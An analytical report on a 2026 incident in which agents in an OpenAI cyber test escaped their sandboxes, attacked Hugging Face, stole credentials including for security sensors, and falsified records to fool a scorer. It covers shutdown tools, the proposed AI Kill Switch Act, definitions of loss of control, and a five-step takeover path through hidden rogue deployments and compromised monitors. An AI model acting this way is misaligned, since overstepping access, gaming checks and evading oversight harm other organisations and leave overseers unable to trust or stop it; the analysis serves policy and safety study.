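OpenAI is developing a tool that would find and halt tests across the company by type of work, type of agent or task. With it, staff could have stopped every ExploitGym run on 19 July without first finding each one. The tool could still miss some agents, depending on the category staff chose. Stopping all agents on the internal model would have missed the ones that reused the stolen key, because they ran on a different model. An order to stop ExploitGym could miss agents doing other work with the same stolen credentials.

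The company is also working on a system that would end tests automatically if paged staff do not answer within a short time. The company has not published a time limit. The system could prevent harm at night or when a page fails to arrive, but it would also sometimes stop harmless work.

Whether a stop is worthwhile depends on its cost and on how likely the alert is to be right. Suppose that *p* is the probability of a real attack, *L* is the loss if it continues and *C* is the cost of stopping harmless work. Stopping has the lower expected cost when

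*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or *p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*)

If a missed attack would do 100 times as much harm as a false stop, staff should stop the work whenever the chance of an attack is above about 1 per cent. If it would do only three times as much harm, the threshold rises to 25 per cent. Interrupting an internal test usually does little harm, since researchers can repeat it. Stopping an agent running part of a hospital's computer system could do much more, and switching off many such agents together could do further harm, as the simultaneous withdrawal of automated traders did in 2010.

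Stopping a whole category makes false alarms much more expensive. Suppose that a monitor wrongly raises a severe alert in one run out of 1,000, and that any such alert automatically ends the whole series. In a series of 20,000 runs, the chance of finishing without a false stop is

0.999^20,000 ≈ 2 × 10^−9

So the series would almost never finish. For a 90 per cent chance of finishing, the monitor could make only about one such mistake in 190,000 runs. This is a good reason to let staff judge an alert first and to terminate runs automatically only if they don't respond.

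Pausing the runs, where the system allows it, would also make mistakes less harmful, because agents could resume where they left off. But a pause doesn't revoke credentials that other agents hold or stop programs running elsewhere. The shutdown tool also needs its own protection, since agents had already stolen credentials for the security tool's sensors by the afternoon of 19 July.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

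OpenAI decided for itself how to shut down the agents. On 23 July, two days after it disclosed its part in the attack, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says the bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to shut them down.

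The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days after it became law to write the rules. Companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. A company that offers such a system to others would have to comply if it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year.

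Companies would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after becoming aware of it. There are four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
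- A "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, which broadly means that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

The department could then order a company to slow, restrict or shut down the system, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. A company that defied the order could be fined up to $20 million a day. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the government would have no switch of its own and would depend on the company to carry out the order.

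The bill does not count events that happen during red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find a system's flaws) or other structured testing. This exception makes sense for most tests, because researchers often try to provoke this behaviour and would otherwise have to report many successful experiments. But it might exclude the July attack, which began in a structured test. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a "controlled environment", so regulators could argue that the exception stopped applying when the agents escaped. OpenAI could reply that ExploitGym was "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. Congress could settle this by limiting the exception to events whose effects stay inside the test.

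It is also unclear whether the bill would cover the internal model, which OpenAI had not released. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the bill as applying to systems that a company offers to others. The text could also mean that a company that qualifies through its public products must be able to shut down its expensive internal models too.

Even if the July attack had counted as a covered incident, the reporting deadline would not have made OpenAI act sooner. The company connected its agents to the attack on 20 July and disclosed this the next day. If it had treated the June discovery of the message board as a covered incident, its report would have been due on 12 July, the day after agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers. Only a report about what one team saw in late May would have been due well before the attack.

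Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, doubts that the government could use such a law quickly enough to deal with a cyberattack. He also warns, in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), that companies might do only what the law requires, which would create "a sort of false baseline of safety". His first objection is persuasive about emergency orders, since the department would have to establish that an incident had occurred and consult two other officials. It is less persuasive about the duty to have a shutdown ready, because companies could shut their systems down without waiting for an order.

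The article also reports concern that the bill is a hurried reaction to one incident. The version on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, so at least that version was not a response to it.

The most useful provision may be the requirement that, after a shutdown order, the company confirm that it has carried out the shutdown and the department verify this through an audit, inspection or similar review. If OpenAI had given such a confirmation on 23 July, an audit might have found the version that was still available six days later. But the actions listed in the bill concern the model and its users. They do not include cancelling credentials that agents stole from other companies or removing what agents left on other people's systems, although the department could perhaps add these in its rules.

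As of 26 November 2026, the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January. Otherwise its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

### Copies that other people run

A developer can shut down a model only on computers it controls or can get others to turn off. In July this was enough to end the runs, because the agents' model ran on OpenAI's systems even when their programs ran elsewhere. It would not be enough for an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, or for a model whose weights someone has stolen. Withdrawing the official download would not delete the copies that people already have.

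The proposed law would do little about those copies. In deciding which systems and companies to cover, the department would have to consider how developers make weights available, but the bill exempts organisations that run or share a model only for personal, academic or other non-commercial purposes. A criminal group running a stolen copy might not meet the revenue threshold, and would be unlikely to obey an order anyway. The bill treats a system gaining unauthorised access to its own weights as a loss-of-control scenario, but reporting the theft would not get the copy back.

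When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it thought the agents might be using an open-weight model. If so, perhaps no company could have stopped them, and Hugging Face would have had to rely on keeping them out. Hugging Face was itself using an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to analyse the attack. It had first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. No outside company could switch GLM-5.2 off, so Hugging Face could continue its investigation on its own computers.

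## Whether the incident was a loss of control

OpenAI could end the July agents' runs because the model behind them never left OpenAI's systems. But staff did not begin ending runs until eight and a half days after the agents first extracted data from Hugging Face. People who disagree about whether this was a loss of control mostly accept both facts. They differ over whether "control" means being able to stop a system or keeping it within its limits.

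### What the definitions require

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on risks from general-purpose AI, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. An AI system that merely does something its developer did not intend does not meet this definition. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control".

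The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets a lower threshold for loss of control. It describes the risk as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and does not require the loss to be permanent. Loss of control is one of four risks that developers must always assess under the code, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts established by the UN General Assembly, has a similar definition in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system.

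California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, does not define "loss of control". It requires developers to report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happened outside a test designed to provoke it.

*AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, treats loss of control as a matter of degree. It defines control as lost when a system has gone so far beyond its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the results. The institute's warning levels run from 0, normal operation, to 5, where control mechanisms are fundamentally compromised and corrective measures do not work.

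Some researchers use "loss of control" much more loosely. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) applies it to agents whose actions have effects outside their approved scope, and audits 22 incidents. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) also applies it to agents that break their operating limits, even on legitimate tasks they could have completed properly. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's summary, a 2025 US Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, includes systems that operate "beyond their intended scope" in its definition.

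Apollo Research found the same split when it reviewed existing definitions. Some concern the loss of reliable direction or oversight, while others require having no clear way to regain control. It proposes three grades instead: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control.

### Applying the definitions to July 2026

The definitions depend on different combinations of five questions about the operator, the agents and the harm.

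| Question | What happened | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did OpenAI know? | Staff had seen earlier warning signs, but did not connect the agents with Hugging Face until 20 July | Not for over a week |
| Could OpenAI have stopped the agents? | Their model ran on OpenAI's systems throughout | Yes |
| Did OpenAI stop them? | Staff began ending runs on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had cut the agents off | Yes, but too late to protect Hugging Face |
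| Did the agents resist being stopped? | Some took their loss of access for an ordinary fault, and none is known to have fought the shutdown | Apparently not |
| Was the harm reversible? | Hugging Face rebuilt machines and replaced credentials, but nobody can take back copied data | Partly |

These answers give different verdicts under different definitions.

| Definition | What it requires | Did July meet it? |
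|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | No practical or clear way to regain control | No |
| *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* and Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | People cannot reliably direct or stop the system | Arguably, for several days |
| SB 53 | Death or bodily injury, or serious deception of the developer | No for injury, unclear for deception |
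| Institute for Security and Technology, Level 5 | Corrective measures do not work | No |
| Bouke and *The Missing Boundary* | Effects outside the agent's authorised limits | Yes |

The word "reliably" makes the EU and UN definitions hard to apply. OpenAI's shutdown worked once staff tried it, but one success is weak evidence of reliability. If attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, one success rules out only success rates below 5 per cent at the 5 per cent significance level. Ruling out rates below 95 per cent would take 59 successes in a row, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. The UN panel is therefore right that stopping this incident is no assurance of control over more capable agents. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* presents the July incident as a warning of "one possible route to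 loss of human control", which is more cautious than calling it a loss of control.

It is harder to say whether the incident falls under SB 53's deception provision than under its injury provision. ExploitGym was not designed to provoke deception, and agents tried to falsify records that OpenAI's staff might also read. But the agents were trying to fool a scorer, and a regulator would have to decide whether that counts as deceiving the developer.

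On 6 August, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI at Level 2 on its scale, because the agents had acted against real systems and every incident involved acquiring resources without authorisation. METR's findings about falsified transcripts, published 20 days later, may justify a higher level, because the signs of Level 4 include strategic concealment, measurable harm and at least three warning indicators in one case.

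The institute had already identified two indicators in the Hugging Face attack, unauthorised acquisition and the pursuit of an unintended goal. The agents' efforts to make cheating look legitimate could count as a third, scheming. Level 4 also refers to widespread incidents, which are harder to establish from a few laboratories. Even if the July events were rated Level 4, they would fall below the level at which corrective measures fail.

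### The case for less than a full loss of control

The strongest evidence for this view is that the model stayed on OpenAI's infrastructure. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) calls the incident an early example of an AI system that has "gone rogue", but adds that the agents did not "exfiltrate themselves from OpenAI's infrastructure". If agents had copied the model's weights to computers elsewhere, ending the runs at OpenAI would not have stopped those copies.

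Scott Alexander's *The Hugging Face Incident*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, relays the economist Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves and a true "rogue AI" that evades human control. The July agents escaped their sandboxes and went unnoticed by OpenAI for a while, but they did not evade the shutdown.

The known damage was also limited. According to Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, Hugging Face says the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently related to ExploitGym or CyberGym. Recorded Future, which sells security services, adds that the agents mostly used techniques familiar from human attacks. But the amount of damage is weak evidence about control, because agents can be out of control without causing harm, and these agents had enough access to do much more harm than they did.

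The agents' aims are better evidence. They directed their recorded deception at an automated scorer, and METR found that they were mainly interested in Hugging Face to learn how that scorer worked. OpenAI, as quoted in *Deviant Machines* (2026), calls the effort "a failed metagame", because the agents were trying to outwit a check that did not exist. The agents were also not united against people. One called breaking into Hugging Face's machines "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't".

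This describes what the July agents were trying to do more than what such models can do. In AISI's test that month, an agent invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer. The Institute for Security and Technology considered that case the most worrying of those it reviewed because it combined hacking with manipulating a person.

Another reason to resist the label is that the conditions for a loss of control can exist without one occurring. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three things AI systems need: sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully and an environment that provides the opportunity. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, says all three "came together in a real system, not a laboratory" in the summer of 2026. But each condition comes in degrees, and some of each may not be enough for a loss of control.

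The July incident weakens one reassurance in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February. The report stated that agents could not operate autonomously for long, because they lost track of longer tasks and often could not adapt to obstacles. The July agents continued a campaign for days, partly by passing work and information between runs. They did not show the other ability the report describes as important, to keep operating despite attempts to shut them down.

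### The case that OpenAI did lose control

In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, published in late July, Casey Newton wrote that "OpenAI lost control of its models" and "essentially left its models unattended for days on end". Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor. His argument does not depend on the agents having feelings or a will of their own. A company can be responsible for its models' behaviour without fully controlling them.

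80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* claims more broadly that "we are losing control of AI agents". It cites the attacks on Hugging Face and the later attacks on OpenAI's own systems. Several incidents within a few months support the claim that control is getting worse, but companies were also looking harder for incidents after July, which would make them seem more frequent.

The best argument for calling the incident a loss of control is that a power to stop agents does not constrain them if it goes unused. A sleeping driver has working brakes, but few people would say the car is under control. From 8 to 19 July, OpenAI neither directed nor effectively limited what the agents on the board did, and it had no plan to stop them because it did not know about the attack.

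Bouke's model of agent incidents makes this more precise. Suppose that an agent has an impossible task and keeps making attempts without a limit. On each attempt, *e* is the chance that it escapes its permitted scope, *g* is the chance that it gives up safely and *d* is the chance that a monitor stops it. If these chances stay constant, the probability that it eventually escapes is

*e* ÷ (*e* + *g* + *d*)

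For illustration, let *e* be 0.001 and *g* be 0.0001, since persistent agents rarely give up. If nobody is watching, *d* is zero and the probability of escape is about 91 per cent. If a monitor has a 1 per cent chance of stopping the agent on each attempt (*d* = 0.01), the probability falls to about 9 per cent. In this formula, an off switch lowers the probability of escape only if there is some chance that someone will use it.

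How the attack was discovered offers some support for this view. *Deviant Machines* reports that Hugging Face's security software connected the first signals of the attack but "failed to correctly raise the alert's criticality", so it did not page the on-call team. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack only while investigating an alert about its own package store.

One press report, if correct, would greatly strengthen the case that the incident was a loss of control. Platformer quotes Reuters as reporting that in some cases during earlier tests of OpenAI's models, "monitoring systems had been disconnected". The claim comes from one unnamed person, and Reuters could not establish a link with the July attack. If agents disconnected monitors to avoid human oversight, that would challenge control more directly than breaking into another company.

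On the evidence so far, "temporary loss of control" describes the July incident reasonably well. OpenAI lost effective control of the agents on the board for about eleven days, then regained it with losses it could bear. Without "temporary", the phrase suggests to many specialists that OpenAI had no way to regain control.

### Cotra's argument that July was halfway to a takeover

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote in late August that the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to Platformer. In the scenario she has in mind, agents first take over the AI company itself.

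Cotra's figure describes how far agents' behaviour has moved from the reward hacks publicly known six months earlier, and is not a probability. In those earlier hacks, a single agent might edit a test or open a file of answers. In July, more than 1,000 agents worked on projects that outlasted individual runs and tried to conceal their cheating. Cotra sees large increases in the scale of misbehaviour, cooperation between agents, the ambition and duration of their goals, and their deceptiveness. She thinks another jump of this size could motivate agents to establish a rogue deployment, in which they keep running inside the company without its knowledge or permission.

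From there, her argument has five steps:

1. Agents establish a rogue deployment and keep it hidden.
2. They compromise the security and monitoring systems that could find it.
3. They draw newer, more capable models into the group and try to align them with its interests.
4. The company hands more of its operations and AI development to these agents, until they control both.
5. Governments and armed forces come to depend on the systems, which gives the agents a chance to seize power by force.

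Cotra expects frontier agents to be capable of the first step, a rogue deployment, within six months, by about the end of February 2027. She expanded her explanation on 30 August in response to readers' questions. The six-month estimate does not cover the whole takeover, and agents capable of a rogue deployment may not attempt one.

Agents did parts of the first step in July. They created administrator accounts, started their own workloads and left a key that agents on another model used later. But a rogue deployment also has to keep running a model, which takes computing power. The amount might be too small to notice, because thirty hidden agents among 30,000 legitimate ones would add only 0.1 per cent to computing use. A company would have a better chance of finding the hidden agents by checking that an authorised person or program had launched every run.

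The lack of a motive is a bigger gap. Most of the July agents were trying to pass a test, which gave them no reason to stay hidden for months. Redwood Research replies that models could create "a lasting rogue foothold inside the AI company" even if they remain mostly short-sighted. Each agent might leave a little access for the next without any of them planning a permanent presence. The reused key makes this plausible. Redwood is not an entirely independent source, since Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt investigated the incident with Cotra.

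The evidence that the agents compromised security is mixed. They stole credentials for OpenAI's security sensors and falsified some records, but METR did not find them changing logs retroactively. Cotra thinks they could easily have hidden more if they had focused on fooling human investigators instead of the scorer. She may be right, but nobody has tested this, and the agents spent days trying to fool the scorer without completing a general method.

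The July incident is much weaker evidence that agents could recruit newer models. The internal model may have learned to use message boards from earlier agents' activity, so habits can spread between models without any agent planning it. Deliberately shaping a new model's goals is harder, and the new model would also have to keep the secret. Some agents in the July incident refused to join the attack, but none is known to have reported it.

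The last two steps depend heavily on what people do. Companies already run tens of thousands of agents for research, so it is easy to believe they will delegate more. But they could keep security tools, model storage and launch permissions outside the agents' control. Military dependence would probably take longer than six months to develop, and other companies or governments might notice the problem in the meantime.

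A chain of this kind is completed only if all five steps happen. If each step had an 80 per cent chance, given that the earlier ones had happened, the whole chain would have about a 33 per cent chance. At 50 per cent each, it would have about a 3 per cent chance. These numbers are illustrative, and success at one step could make the next much easier. But "halfway" is still a poor guide to the remaining risk, because going from editing a test to attacking Hugging Face may be much easier than going from there to controlling a company.

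Cotra's argument is more convincing as a warning about rogue deployments than as a measure of how close a takeover is. Cotra identifies a specific next step that would be harder to notice than the July attack, and some of the behaviour it would require has already occurred.

### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Newton and the Foundation for American Innovation could agree on every event in July and still disagree about whether to call them a loss of control. More transcripts would not settle whether a company has control when it can stop its agents but does not know that it should. The definition matters in practice because a law using the loosest one would require reports of many minor violations, while a law using the strictest would require a report only once it was too late for the report to help much.

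Other disagreements are factual, such as which goal the agents pursued. The UN panel's brief states that agents "collectively pursued a goal that developers had not assigned", as quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. They may instead have pursued the assigned goal, a passing score, by forbidden means. The difference matters for forecasting, because agents that pursue only a score should stop when scoring ends. Some agents helped others after giving up on their own tasks, which is evidence of a broader goal, but training to cooperate could also explain their behaviour.

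No one knows whether the July agents would have resisted a shutdown. They may never have had the chance, since OpenAI ended their runs from outside. Researchers could study this by running a similar population in a fully isolated environment, telling the agents that people were about to stop them, and seeing whether any tried to prevent it.

The clearest sign of lost control would be new, unauthorised runs that kept appearing after OpenAI had learned of the agents, ended their runs and revoked their access. This did not happen in July. If OpenAI could not end the new runs even with help from other companies and governments, the incident would meet the strictest definitions of loss of control. One example would be agents running a copied model on computers that nobody could locate.

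A successful rogue deployment might produce no such sign, because nobody would know to order a stop. A company could look for rogue deployments by comparing the total computing its chips perform with its list of authorised runs, using measurements from hardware that agents cannot alter. A persistent difference that staff could not explain would be a good reason to stop everything until they found the cause, though it would not prove that there was a rogue deployment.
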